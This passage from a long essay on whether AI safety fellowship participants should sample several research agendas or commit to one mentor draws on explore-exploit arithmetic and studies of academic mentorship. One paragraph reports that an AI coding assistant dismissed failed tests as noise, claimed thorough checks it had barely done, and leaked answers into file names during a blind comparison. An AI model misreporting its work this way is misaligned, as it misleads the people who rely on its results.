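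MATS also publishes broader figures. Its call for Summer 2026 applications said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and its Winter 2027 page gives 75% for people who took part before 2026. Either figure would be impressive for a program of a few months, though many participants were determined to enter the field anyway. Neither shows how many people still work on the agenda they started with. MATS could work this out from its alumni's publications and jobs, and the result would be good evidence of how much a first choice matters. If most alumni had changed agendas within two years and were doing well, choosing badly at the start would do less harm than supporters of sampling fear.

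Participants' uncertainty can outlast the program. When MATS surveyed participants at the end of its four-month extension in 2024, at least 60% of the 16 respondents were uncertain about their career direction, and one question that came up was which research agendas are most promising. They had already spent ten weeks in the main program before the extension. More sampling at the start might have helped them, but they might also have had the same doubts afterward, since experienced researchers still disagree about which agendas are most promising.

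Extension participants described the main program as a "melting pot of ideas", where they got to know the field and started their projects. The main program therefore served partly as exploration, at least for people who continued. Most of them appreciated having fewer events and commitments in the extension, and about 75% finished and published their work in some form. One participant, Sara Price, found the extension better for exploring independently and working with people from other streams, because it was less structured. MATS has since launched a Residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with an ambitious agenda of their own, which gives some people much more time for independent work.

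### Sampling across programs

Some newcomers explore by doing more than one program. Christopher Clay examined 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. About 12% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11% did another afterward. These rates varied a lot between programs. In MATS, 15% had done one before and 7% did one after, while in ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge, about 10% had done one before and about 20% did one after.

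Clay found it inefficient that so many people did a second fellowship. One commenter thought it was plausibly fine, since some people need about three months of funding and mentorship to change careers and others need six. A second fellowship can also give someone a full project under a different mentor, which is a far better sample of that mentor's work than a week in another stream. But fellows have to get through another very competitive application, and the LinkedIn profiles Clay relied on don't show whether people changed agendas or continued with the same one. He says fellows are much less likely to list less competitive, earlier-stage programs on LinkedIn, so the real shares of people who did more than one program are probably higher.

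The Anthropic stream's week of trial projects is probably the closest thing to sampling inside MATS, and it would be a good place to collect evidence. Before the trials, each fellow could write down which project they expected to like best and how well they expected to do on it. A week of sampling would be hard to justify if the trials rarely changed anyone's mind. If they often did, the organizers could later ask those fellows whether they were glad they had changed their minds.

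### A randomized comparison

A program could test the two schedules directly by randomly assigning fellows to them within each stream. Suppose it has 120 fellows whose mentors all agree to either schedule. One group would start a project with their mentor on the first day. The other would spend a week in each of two different streams, then decide whether to return to their original mentor or ask to switch.

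Drawing lots within each stream matters because agendas differ in how quickly they produce results. Otherwise one group might happen to contain more interpretability researchers and publish more papers for that reason alone. The program should also compare all participants by assigned group, including those who skipped the sampling. Attendance at Alignment 201 suggests that quite a few would skip it, and leaving them out would make the sampling group look more diligent than it was.

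The measure used could decide the result. A poster in week twelve favors the group that started first, since its members had two more weeks to work. A better main measure would be the quality of each fellow's best piece of work after a year, judged by researchers who don't know which schedule the fellow followed. Most fellows continue into an extension, so this would give the sampling group time to benefit from a better choice.

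The program could measure breadth and taste more directly than it has so far. For breadth, fellows could write a one-page explanation of an agenda outside their stream, and researchers who work on that agenda could judge whether they had understood it. For taste, fellows could predict which of ten project proposals would produce useful results, then compare their predictions with what happened. Researchers can misjudge results, and it sometimes takes years to see that work was useful, but both tests would be more informative than fellows' ratings of themselves.

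One cohort would probably be too small for a firm answer. With 60 fellows in each group, the program would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is roughly an increase from 50% to 75% in the share of fellows who publish. Two weeks of sampling is unlikely to have such a large effect in either direction. With four cohorts (240 fellows in each group), the program could detect a difference about half that size. If only half the mentors agreed to take part, it would need eight cohorts.

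Fellows who started immediately would also hear what their friends had learned in other streams, which would make the two groups more alike and any effect harder to detect. Mentors might object too, since they would have to supervise visitors for a week and might lose someone they had chosen. For these reasons, a program might start with a few pairs of streams whose mentors already work well together, such as one on interpretability and one on AI control.

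Nanda's stream could use a simpler lottery to find out how much its exploration phase teaches. If he is confident about his top 24 applicants but sees little difference among the next 16, he could draw lots for the remaining eight places, then compare the eight people who got in with the eight who did not. Ten rounds would give him 80 people in each group. That would take years, but he would give up very little, because he has to turn away half of those 16 people anyway.

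## How many weeks of sampling a short program can afford

No program has published a trial like this, so for now the best way to compare the two schedules is arithmetic. It can show how long a program has to be, and how short the sampling period, before sampling is worth the weeks it takes, though not which schedule is better for a particular participant.

### The explore-exploit problem

Lena's choice resembles what computer scientists call a bandit problem, after the slot machines once known as one-armed bandits. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Aleksandrs Slivkins, 2019) sets out the standard version, in which a gambler faces several machines that look identical but pay different amounts on average. In each round the gambler plays one machine and sees only what that machine pays. Playing the machine that has paid best so far is exploitation, and trying another to learn more about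 it is exploration.

The simplest strategy is to play each machine N times and then stay with the one that has the highest average. Slivkins measures the cost of a strategy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of playing the best machine in every round. With two machines, the regret has two parts:

- **Exploring.** The gambler spends N rounds on the worse machine.
- **Choosing wrongly.** The averages may mislead the gambler, who then loses a little in every remaining round. The likely size of that loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

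A larger N increases the first part and reduces the second. The best N is about T^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where T is the total number of rounds. If T is eight times as large, the gambler should explore for about four times as long. The time spent exploring therefore grows with the horizon (the time left to use what one learns), but its share of the total falls.

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Participants made four set plays on two simulated machines, then had either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine to learn about it can help only if there are later choices in which to use that knowledge. Participants explored more when they had six choices left.

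In a related puzzle, the secretary problem, the best strategy is to look at the first 37% of the options without choosing any, then take the next one that beats them all. 80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* explains why this is too much exploring for most careers. In the puzzle, exploring has no downside, and only finding the single best option counts as success. Going back to an earlier option is also not allowed, which makes 37% too low, but 80,000 Hours thinks this matters less. It suggests that people who want to have a large impact could make exploration a top priority for 5–20% of their career, or two to eight years.

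Lena can't simply apply that percentage to twelve weeks. Trying an agenda takes about as long whether she has three months left or forty years, so a short program has room for far fewer trials.

### A toy model of the time budget

Suppose Lena's fit with each agenda is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Sampling an agenda takes s weeks, reveals her fit exactly and produces nothing else. After sampling, she works on the best agenda she has found, and her output is her fit multiplied by the weeks left. One unit of output is a week of work on an agenda that suits her perfectly. This is a toy model with numbers made up to keep the sums easy.

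If Lena commits blind, her fit averages 1/2, so her output averages T/2. If she samples n agendas (at least two) and chooses the best, her fit averages n/(n+1). This is because n random points divide the range from 0 to 1 into n+1 gaps that are equal on average, and the highest point lies one gap below 1. Her average output is then:

n/(n+1) × (T − ns)

If each sample takes 1.5 weeks of a twelve-week program, taking two samples raises a participant's average fit from 1/2 to 2/3 but leaves her only nine weeks to work. Her output is 6.0 (2/3 × 9), the same as if she had committed without sampling (1/2 × 12).

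| Assumptions | Commit blind | Two samples | Three samples | Four samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks, 1.5 weeks per sample | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 weeks, 1.5 weeks per sample | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 38 weeks (with a six-month extension), 1.5 weeks per sample | 19.0 | 23.3 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| 12 weeks, fit only ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 | 6.0 | 5.25 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 12 weeks, 0.75 weeks per sample | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.2 |

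Two samples beat committing blind only if the horizon (T) is more than eight times the length of a sample (s). With 1.5-week samples, the horizon must exceed twelve weeks, so a ten-week program like the Autumn 2026 cohort is too short. The best number of samples is roughly √(1 + T/s) − 1, which gives two for twelve weeks and about four for 38. With the extension, four samples would use half of the main program and still give Lena about 35% more output than committing blind. A fifth sample would lower her output slightly, to 25.4.

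How much a person's fit varies between agendas matters as much as the length of the program. If every agenda suits Lena moderately well, she gains little from sampling. 80,000 Hours similarly says that an option is most worth trying when it might be much better than the current best guess, when the person is very unsure about it, and when a trial would settle the question fairly quickly. Lena has never tried to formalize a concept, so agent foundations meets the first two conditions for her, but a trial would take too long to settle the question. AI control would be quicker to test, but she can already guess how she would do at it.

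Some streams explore for much longer than this. Boyd Kane, a MATS fellow from January to March 2026, writes in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* that his stream spent about five of its twelve weeks running small experiments to find a project that excited people. As far as he could tell, most other streams spent no more than two weeks looking at one or two projects. A participant who explores for five weeks has seven left and needs an average fit of 6/7 to match the 6.0 from committing blind. The best of six samples has an average fit of 6/7, so five weeks of exploring does better than committing blind if it includes more than six informative trials, each taking about four working days or less.

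Kane and his teammate submitted a paper to a major machine learning conference, but they finished it after the main program. They were also choosing between projects with the same mentors, so changing projects was easier for them than changing streams would have been.

### Changing the assumptions

Real samples can mislead. Suppose two samples point Lena to the better agenda three times out of four. The better of two agendas has an average fit of 2/3 and the worse 1/3, so her fit would average 0.58. Over twelve weeks her output would fall to 5.25, below the 6.0 she would get by committing without sampling. Over 38 weeks, with the extension, it would be 20.4, still above the 19.0 from committing. In that case, two samples are worth taking as long as they identify the better agenda more than about 63% of the time.

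How reliably a short sample identifies the better agenda depends on how different the agendas are. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, explains that the better of two options can't be identified if T, the number of trials, is very small compared with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between their average payoffs. If a participant's fit with two agendas differs by 0.1, then 1/Δ² is 100. Someone who gets one useful piece of feedback each working day receives 60 in a twelve-week program, and someone who gets one a week receives twelve. But with a gap that small, the wrong choice would lower the participant's total payoff by only about 1.2 units over the program. If the gap is 0.5, 1/Δ² is only four, and the wrong choice would lower the total by 6. Short samples are therefore better for ruling out a bad fit than for finding the best one.

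The toy model also assumes that Lena's first agenda is a random draw, although she applied to the stream and her mentor chose her from many applicants. Suppose this selection gave her the better of two random agendas. Committing to it would then yield 8.0 units in twelve weeks, and any 1.5-week samples would lower that total. Over 38 weeks, committing would yield 25.3 units, while sampling that agenda and two others would yield 26.8. Sampling would therefore gain her 1.5 units, compared with 6.6 for someone whose first agenda is random.

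This is a good reason for fellows who got their first-choice stream to stay in it, but it applies much less to those who ranked their stream low or not at all. Mentors also choose fellows for what they can already do, which may not be the work that would suit them best after a year.

Sampling takes less time away from the final project when skills carry over. If half of what Lena learns during a sample is useful on whichever agenda she chooses, each 1.5-week sample sets her back only 0.75 weeks. Three samples in twelve weeks would then give her 7.3. The assumption that half carries over is more realistic for samples of AI control and interpretability than for a sample of agent foundations.

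Start-up time can favor either committing or sampling. Suppose any agenda takes 1.5 weeks to set up before Lena can produce anything, and she learns her fit during that time. Committing would then give her 5.25, since it also requires setup, and two samples would still give her 6.0. But if setup takes four weeks and she can't judge her fit any sooner, committing gives 4.0 and two samples give only 2.7. With the same four-week setup in a 38-week program, two samples would again give more, 20.0 compared with 17.0. A participant who can borrow a stream's working code and data for a trial therefore has a much stronger case for sampling than one who must start from nothing.

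### Starting on one agenda and leaving if it goes badly

So far Lena has decided, before seeing any results, how many agendas to sample. Slivkins writes that it is usually better to adjust exploration as results arrive. With two machines, for example, a gambler can alternate between them until one is clearly better and then drop the other.

More simply, Lena could start her mentor's project on the first day and judge her fit after 1.5 weeks. If it is above 1/2, she stays; if it is below, she commits to another agenda without sampling it first. She stays half the time, with an average fit of 3/4 and an output of 9.0, and leaves the other half, with an average output of 5.6. Overall she averages 7.3, well above the 6.0 from either committing blind or planning two samples. She does better because she spends time on a second agenda only when the first is a poor fit, and because the early weeks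 on an agenda she keeps count toward her project.

This assumes that Lena loses no time by moving. If she instead loses three weeks finding another mentor and catching up, she should leave only if her fit is below about 0.36, and her average output falls to 6.7. She still does better on average than if she had committed without sampling first, because she moves only when she expects to gain from it.

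However, the sums leave out the harm that switching can do to a participant's reference and chance of an extension. Participants would risk less if a second mentor agreed before the program to take them, or if they could change projects within a stream that has several mentors. The Anthropic stream works roughly like this. If fellows try two projects in its trial week, the toy model gives 7.3 for twelve weeks.

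80,000 Hours similarly recommends that people start with the career path that would be best if it went unusually well, continue if it goes well, and otherwise move to the next. This advice implies that an applicant torn between two streams should start with the one with the higher upside, provided they have a fallback.

Participants can also sample before the program starts, without using program weeks. Two samples beforehand would give Lena 8.0 in twelve weeks. The exploration phase in Neel Nanda's stream offers part of this benefit within one agenda. Nanda writes in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* that its first three weeks are part-time, so people can do some of their exploring alongside a job or a degree.

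### What sets the horizon

Mentors and participants can disagree about sampling simply because they have different time horizons. A mentor who wants a result by the symposium is planning for twelve weeks, and two samples at 1.5 weeks each bring no benefit in that time. They are much more useful to a participant who expects to use the knowledge gained from them for years.

The extension matters most for this calculation, but nobody is sure of getting one. If Lena has the average fellow's 75% chance of a six-month extension, her expected horizon is 31.5 weeks. Committing would give her 15.8 on average, two samples 19.0 and four samples 20.4. But sampling leaves her with less to show in the first twelve weeks, which could lower her chance of an extension. If two samples reduced it from 75% to 56%, they would be no better than committing. MATS says it has recently accepted about 80% of the fellows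 who applied for an extension, so most people have some room for a slower start, though someone already close to the borderline may not.

An extension can also end early. Kane says MATS is happy for fellows to leave once they find full-time work, and he roughly estimates that 10–15% of his cohort received job offers during the main program or soon after. Fellows who leave keep using what they learned about their fit if the new job is on the same agenda, but otherwise they have had less time to use it than they expected.

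Over a whole career, the toy model gives roughly the same answer as 80,000 Hours. If someone has forty years ahead and needs six months in a job to judge their fit, the best plan is eight trials, which take four years, or 10% of the career. Three weeks is very little time by comparison. But a long career also gives Lena many later opportunities to explore, so its length isn't by itself a reason to explore during the program. She would also have to expect that sampling will be easier there, or that learning her fit early will save her from a long detour.

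AI could shorten all these horizons by taking over most research, but when this will happen is very uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025), who built a quantitative model to forecast when AI will surpass human abilities, write that such predictions inherently require "much intuition and guesswork".

Lena's decision depends little on the exact date, though. Suppose AI takes over most alignment research two years after her program starts. With 104 weeks to use what she learns, seven samples would give her 81.8, compared with 52.0 for committing blind. Two samples, which take three weeks, do better than committing blind unless AI takes over within twelve weeks. Expecting that to happen within a few years is therefore not enough reason to rule out three weeks of sampling.

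Work done earlier can be worth more. 80,000 Hours notes that delay matters more for people trying to shape a fast-moving technology, which becomes harder to influence over time. Two samples delay Lena's work by three weeks and raise her average fit by a third. With a long horizon, sampling leaves her worse off only if doing the same work three weeks sooner makes it worth over a third more. That could be true of a safety test that a company needs before it releases a particular AI system. It is much less plausible for most newcomers' first projects, which serve partly as training.

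If AI tools change the daily work of interpretability every year, what Lena learns from a sample applies to her fit for one year rather than for a career. Sampling is still worthwhile over a single year, since five samples give 37.1 over 52 weeks, compared with 26.0 for committing without sampling. But she should be careful about what she tests. Enjoying an afternoon of debugging is weak evidence of fit if AI will soon do the debugging, and noticing why a result can't be right is probably better evidence.

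### Whether AI tools make samples cheaper

AI tools might also shorten the samples. In the toy model of a twelve-week program, the two plans tie when a sample takes 1.5 weeks, but sampling has a clear advantage when it takes 0.75. Shorter samples still help if the tools speed up the main project just as much, because each remaining week then produces more under either plan, while a sample takes up less of the program.

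The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. As Fortune reported, it ran an experiment with 16 experienced software developers, who expected AI tools to make them faster. Instead, their tasks took 19% longer with the tools, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Program participants' impressions that AI has sped up their research therefore need some independent check.

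METR now thinks AI tools probably speed developers up more than they did in early 2025. *AI Made Developers Slower Then December Happened*, a 2026 article on the follow-up, gives an estimated speedup of 18% for developers who returned from the first study and 4% for new recruits. METR calls these data very weak evidence for the size of the change, because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several AI agents at once. If each sample took 18% less time, two samples in twelve weeks would give Lena 6.4. If each took 4% less, they would give her 6.1. Even 6.4 is only a small advantage, and a slightly misleading sample could cancel it.

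Newcomers trying an unfamiliar agenda may benefit more from AI models than experienced developers, because they spend more of their time learning the basics. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said AI models were very good at lowering the barriers to entering a field and already did junior-level work well. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, he also reports that his MATS participants improved strikingly between two periods six months apart, and he attributes a good part of this to better AI models. One participant built a working AI agent in a day for comparing two models. These are one mentor's impressions, and he may also have become better at selecting and teaching people.

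Kane had never used a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI experiments, before he joined MATS, and at first he left experiments running overnight. Then he realized that 32 GPUs could finish in half an hour what two would do in eight hours, using the same total GPU-hours. He had Anthropic's Claude write nearly all of his code. MATS has since increased its computing budgets, offering fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for the winter cohort, compared with the $8,000 a month it announced for the autumn.

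But Kane also found that he couldn't supervise many experiments at once. He settled on two unrelated experiments, with some smaller analyses alongside. When he tried four, he missed serious logical flaws in all of them. Claude also dismissed failed tests as noise and reported thorough checks it had barely done. When he asked it to set up a blind comparison of datasets, it often put the answer in the file name. He was using models from the first months of 2026 and expected his observations to become outdated quickly.

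Errors like these matter more in a sample than in a long project. Kane had twelve weeks and a weekly meeting with his mentors to catch them. Someone with four days on an unfamiliar agenda might miss them and misjudge the agenda or their own fit. The shorter sample would be less accurate, and in the toy model, a twelve-week program can tolerate very little error. A quick review by someone who works on the agenda would help but would again take a scarce researcher's time.

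Faster samples can also test the AI instead of the participant. Nanda advises people who are learning to code to use AI only as a tutor, because they won't understand code they didn't write. If Claude writes an AI control experiment for Lena in an afternoon, she learns that Claude can do it but not much about herself. If the daily work in that agenda is now mainly directing AI agents and checking their results, the afternoon is a fair trial as long as she does the checking herself. She could choose the question, predict the result before the experiment runs, and read enough of the data to find out whether the result is real.

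The time saved also differs between agendas. AI tools most directly speed up coding and running experiments, which helps people sample interpretability or AI control. They can also make reading faster. Nanda suggests asking a model to set exercises on a paper and correct the answers, rather than summarize it. Someone trying agent foundations could use this to understand an argument sooner, but would still have to find out whether they can tell a useful definition from a useless one.

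## How staying close to a mentor affects later work

The toy model leaves out what Lena's mentor teaches her. Supporters of early specialization expect a close apprenticeship to help her for years, while supporters of sampling fear it will tie her to one person's agenda. MATS is too young for anyone to compare whole careers, but other fields have much longer records. Several research teams have matched doctoral students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) with their mentors and with the papers both later published.

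The students and mentors in these studies mostly chose each other. An able student who found an able mentor might have done as well with someone else, so any of the results could partly reflect who ended up with whom.

### Good mentors or good students

Li, Aste and colleagues (2019), in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, followed 22,601 scientists whose careers lasted at least 20 years. They counted the most-cited 5% of authors in a discipline as top scientists, and checked which juniors had published with one within three years of their first paper. Most juniors weren't in the top 10% for papers, citations or the prestige of their institution. In this group, 27.2% of those with a top coauthor were top scientists by their 20th year, compared with 15.7% of those without. For juniors in the top 10% on all three measures, a top coauthor made no difference.

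Li and colleagues also paired juniors with similar early records, where only one of each pair had a top coauthor. The juniors with a top coauthor went on to write papers that received between 15% (neuroscience) and 38% (physics) more citations. But in a regression that covered everyone and controlled for early record, a top coauthor raised the odds of becoming a top scientist by only 14% to 19%, whereas the rise from 15.7% to 27.2% is a doubling of the odds.

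Such a gap could appear even if top scientists taught their coauthors nothing. Suppose some juniors are strong in ways their early record doesn't show. These juniors have a 40% chance of becoming top scientists and everyone else has a 10% chance, whoever they write with. If 60% of the juniors with a top coauthor are strong, and 20% of those without, then 28% of the first group and 16% of the second will become top scientists. Li and colleagues found almost the same percentages. They acknowledge they can't rule out this kind of selection, though they think the collaboration is the more plausible explanation.

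Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to get around the problem with data on 37,157 mentors and students. They grouped mentors who looked alike on 11 measures, such as citations and number of students, so that each group had only one mentor who later won a scientific prize. They counted only the winner's students who had graduated before the prize, so the prize can't have attracted them. These students were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes as the other mentors' students, or about twice as likely after adjustment for differences such as the students' own citations and coauthors.

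For about ten years after graduation, the future winners' students had fewer citations than the other students (an average of 28 a year against 37). After that, they had more. A study that stopped after five years would have made the future winners look like worse mentors.

Matching can only account for what a database records, though. For example, a student who visits several labs may notice which professor asks the best questions, and a mentor who has won a prize can nominate former students for a later prize.

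Angrist and Diederichs (2025), in *Dissertation Paths*, give the best evidence on how much selection matters. They studied roughly 8,000 people with economics doctorates from eight leading US universities. For each additional paper an advising team's earlier students had published on average, its current students published 0.43 more in the six years after graduating. They then compared whole cohorts at each university as its faculty changed, because the best students in a department choosing the best advisors would affect who advises whom but not the department's average.

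In this comparison, the estimated effect of an advisor's success with earlier students shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Graduates' outcomes improved little when their department hired an advisor with an outstanding record of successful students. Only the advisors' own recent research output still clearly predicted how much students published. The estimates are imprecise, and strong applicants may also choose a university for its advisors, but much of what looks like good mentoring in the individual data is probably selection.

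Lena would therefore do better to judge a mentor by the quality of their current research than by how well their former mentees have done. The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether she should avoid mentors with many students. Ma and colleagues found that students of such mentors did worse, while Angrist and Diederichs found no sign of harm from heavy advising loads.

### Inheriting skills and inheriting topics

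A mentor can pass on skills without passing on topics. Ma and colleagues think the future prizewinners taught tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and mostly learned in person, such as how to select a problem, frame a question and respond to reviewers. Lena's mentor taught her to read a random sample of her data before trusting a result, and she could use that habit in AI control for the rest of her career. She might also take on his topic, lie detection with probes, and his view that it matters, as in the debate about deference.

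Other studies have measured how close students stay to their mentors' topics. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that links papers when other papers cite them together, and checks the result by comparing the papers' content. *Research independence* (2024) compares the abstracts of French doctoral theses with the supervisors' papers from the same years. *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap* (Ding, Liu and colleagues) measures how much new professors' research overlaps with that of their former advisors.

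| Study | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Mentors and students in four sciences | Students whose topics differed more from their mentor's were more likely to win prizes |
| Xing and colleagues | Over 500,000 mentor–student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics | Students at a moderate distance from their mentor's topics had the most citations over long careers |
| Ding and colleagues | 11,289 new biomedical faculty in the US | Those who stayed closer had more grants, papers and citations in their first ten years |
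| *Research independence* | 42,630 French doctorates in science and engineering | A more distant thesis (by one standard deviation) went with a one-point higher chance of an academic career, 2% more papers and 8% fewer citations per paper |
| Angrist and Diederichs | About 8,000 economics doctorates | Students whose thesis cited an advisor published 15% more papers in leading journals within six years |

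The studies cover different stages of a career, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Staying close mostly helps in the first five or ten years, while the benefits of distance show up in prizes and lifetime citations. Xing and colleagues found that, on average, students' early impact came about equally from their mentors' main and secondary topics. The secondary topics then contributed more than the main ones, and after about 20 years so did topics the mentor had never worked on.

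Students who eventually surpassed their mentors had concentrated on their mentors' secondary topics from the start. For Lena, this might mean working on a question her mentor has published on once or twice, where he can still help but hasn't done the best work. However, Xing and colleagues selected these students because they had succeeded, and others may have followed the same path and failed.

Each study also leaves out relevant people. Xing and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 papers, and their regressions covered only careers of 30 years or more, so students who became independent too early and left research are missing. Ding and colleagues looked only at people who had become faculty. If universities prefer candidates with their own agenda, those hired despite close overlap with their mentors may have been unusually strong, which would make overlap look more helpful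 than it was.

Selection could affect the results on topics in either direction. A mentor may let the most capable student choose a new topic, or put that student on the lab's most promising project.

Ding and colleagues also think tacit knowledge explains their result, even though they found that closeness helped. They found that it helped less when the advisor was famous, the opposite of what we'd expect if students had mainly been borrowing their advisor's reputation. Students may pick up a mentor's skills by working on the same topic, in which case they could learn there and leave the topic later. Ding and colleagues also found no link between overlap and how disruptive people's early work was, so staying close for a while didn't seem to make that work more conventional.

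### When to stop writing papers together

Ma and colleagues also found that students who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor were less likely to win prizes. This is weak evidence against close collaboration because the share covers the student's whole career, and a low share is partly a result of a long and successful career. A student who writes four papers with a mentor has a share of 80% if they write one more without the mentor and then leave research, but 4% if they write 96 more without the mentor. The finding on topics may have a similar weakness, because a long career gives a student more time to move away from the mentor's work.

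Studies that separate early from late collaboration are more useful. In the French data, students who had published with their supervisor during the doctorate were 6.6 percentage points more likely to start an academic career than those who had published but never with their supervisor. Angrist and Diederichs found that papers written with an advisor by the year of graduation made no difference to later output.

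Xing and colleagues found that in chemistry and neuroscience, scientists who kept publishing with their mentor after the first five years had less impact over their careers. In physics, scientists who collaborated heavily with their mentor during the first five years had less impact. In all three fields, scientists who shared more collaborators with their mentor did better.

So Lena has little reason to avoid a joint paper with her mentor now, and good reason to get to know his colleagues. She should probably worry if she is still writing most of her papers with him in six years.

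### Practice at choosing a question

Beginners often skip the preparatory part of research, but it may teach the skill that transfers best. In *Shaping scientific careers*, Mattsson and Shibayama divided early-career work on a topic into a preparatory phase, which includes settling on a research question, and a phase of producing results. Scientists who spent more time on preparation went on to do more novel work, while those who spent more time on producing results went on to do less of it. Both effects lasted for over ten years after the scientists had changed topics.

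This finding raises doubts about Nanda's advice that beginners should borrow a question and practice the fast skills first. It suggests that time spent looking for a question isn't wasted, even if the participant later drops the topic. Lena spent nearly all of her twelve weeks producing and checking results. The finding doesn't prove that she should have chosen her own question, because people who are already inventive may enjoy that stage and spend longer on it, and novel work can be wrong or useless. But a mentor could give Lena some practice at choosing questions without a change of stream, for example by having her propose and defend three before he suggests his own.

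### Two mentors in sequence or at once

A newcomer can also avoid inheriting one person's agenda by learning from two people. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists who trained under one mentor for a doctorate and another as a postdoc. They counted a scientist as having continued in academia if he or she later trained at least one person. By that measure, 60% did not continue.

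Trainees were more likely to continue if their doctoral and postdoc mentors worked on dissimilar subjects and their own papers resembled the work of both. Liénard and colleagues conclude that it helps to combine two kinds of expertise. Their full statistical model supports only part of this. It includes the dissimilarity between the mentors and the trainee's closeness to the postdoc mentor, but they dropped closeness to the doctoral mentor because it didn't improve the predictions. The records come from a website that relies on volunteers, who may be more likely to add people who stayed in academia. About 62% of the trainees are neuroscientists.

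These trainees spent years with the first mentor before moving to the second. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, looked instead at students with several supervisors during one doctorate. Among more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, those with several supervisors later supervised more students than those with one. But students whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to later supervise either many students or none. Wuestman and colleagues call this a high-risk, high-gain strategy, because attempts to combine unrelated expertise often fail.

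Someone who has two mentors in sequence can bring a finished set of skills to the second, while someone who has both at once has to learn two subjects and find a connection between them. A participant in an alignment program who spent six weeks on interpretability and then six on agent foundations would have mentors in sequence, but probably wouldn't gain enough skill from the first to combine with anything.

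Many newcomers also have a first mentor before they arrive. The autumn MATS fellow who had published in mathematics and automated planning could commit to one alignment mentor on the first day and still combine two fields, without using program time to gain that breadth. Someone who comes straight from an undergraduate degree has a stronger reason to work with a second alignment mentor, but would probably gain more from doing so after the first project than during it.

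### Laboratory rotations

*A comparison of best practices for doctoral training in Europe and North America* reports that top US universities rarely admit biomedical students to a lab chosen in advance. Many programs have students sample mentors through rotations, which are short stays in several labs, before they pick an advisor.

Pharmacology students at Georgetown can't choose an advisor until they finish their rotations. According to Georgetown University's *Research Rotations*, rotations are meant to help students find a good match, learn methods that could lead to a thesis topic, and see several approaches to science. The university doesn't expect students to complete a project in each lab. University at Buffalo's *Laboratory Rotations* gives the length of each rotation as eight weeks. University of Rochester's *Timeline for Degree Completion for Basic Science PhD Students* lists three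 rotations in the first year of a doctorate that takes five or six years.

Rotations are very common, but there doesn't seem to be a published study that compares the later careers of students who rotated with those of students who went straight into a lab. *Doctoral student experiences in biological sciences laboratory rotations* (2019) draws on interviews with 42 students at highly selective US universities. Such interviews can show how students gather information about labs, but not whether they end up in better ones. The popularity of rotations is some evidence that universities find them useful, though professors also gain short-term workers and a chance to assess future students.

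The order and length of the stays may influence the choice too. *The power of rotation schedules on the career selection decisions of medical students* reports that students first encountered their chosen specialties in week 39 of their schedule on average, and the ones they didn't choose in week 77. They also spent ten weeks on the chosen specialties and only two on the others. Students may have arranged longer stays in subjects they already liked, which would make these raw differences overstate the effect of the schedule. A program that let participants try several agendas could check for the same problem by randomizing which one each participant tried first.

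If each of Rochester's three rotations lasted eight weeks, they would take 24 weeks, or 8% to 9% of the doctorate. The same share of a twelve-week program is one week, about the length of the trial period in the Anthropic stream. With a six-month extension, that share would be about three weeks. A single eight-week rotation would take two thirds of the original twelve weeks.

Rotation students also haven't joined a lab yet, whereas a MATS fellow who tries other streams has already accepted a place from a mentor who expects them back. Programs could more easily copy Rochester's practice of having the student and the mentor each evaluate every rotation. If MATS mentors wrote a short evaluation of each visitor, a participant who spent a week in a second stream would at least leave with another person's written opinion of their work.

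### From a doctorate to twelve weeks

Lena will probably absorb much less of her mentor's tacit knowledge and way of seeing the problem than a doctoral student would. A student who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year puts about 9,600 hours into a five-year doctorate, and a twelve-week program's 480 hours are 5% of that. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that mentors pass on tacit knowledge best face to face, and MATS guarantees Lena only about twelve hours of meetings.

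Li and colleagues put junior researchers in the favored group if they had written at least one paper with a top scientist. That paper could have come out of years of work in the top scientist's lab, so the result doesn't show that brief contact is enough.

A short program could also have a large effect through the contacts it provides. Junior researchers who coauthored with a top scientist early on went on to publish with top scientists more often, which suggests that they gained access to people as well as skills. A reference or an introduction can be just as useful after twelve weeks with a mentor as after five years. The same contacts can also keep a newcomer working on the mentor's agenda, even if the mentor never persuaded them that it was right.

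The measures of success fit alignment poorly too. Liénard and colleagues would count someone who joined an AI company and never supervised a student as having left academia, but many MATS mentors would be delighted with that result. Citation counts favor the most popular agendas, which have the most people available to cite each other.

MATS could use its matching procedure to separate the effect of mentors from the effect of selection. Suppose a mentor has room for four fellows and ranks ten applicants. The fifth is probably about as able as the fourth, and may well join another stream. MATS could compare pairs like these a few years later to see who was doing better research, and compare the text of their papers with the mentor's to see how many had kept the mentor's topics. Each mentor would supply only one or two pairs per cohort, so the comparison would take several years, but with 100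 mentors it could soon include a few hundred people.

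## Whether researchers who explore before they focus do better

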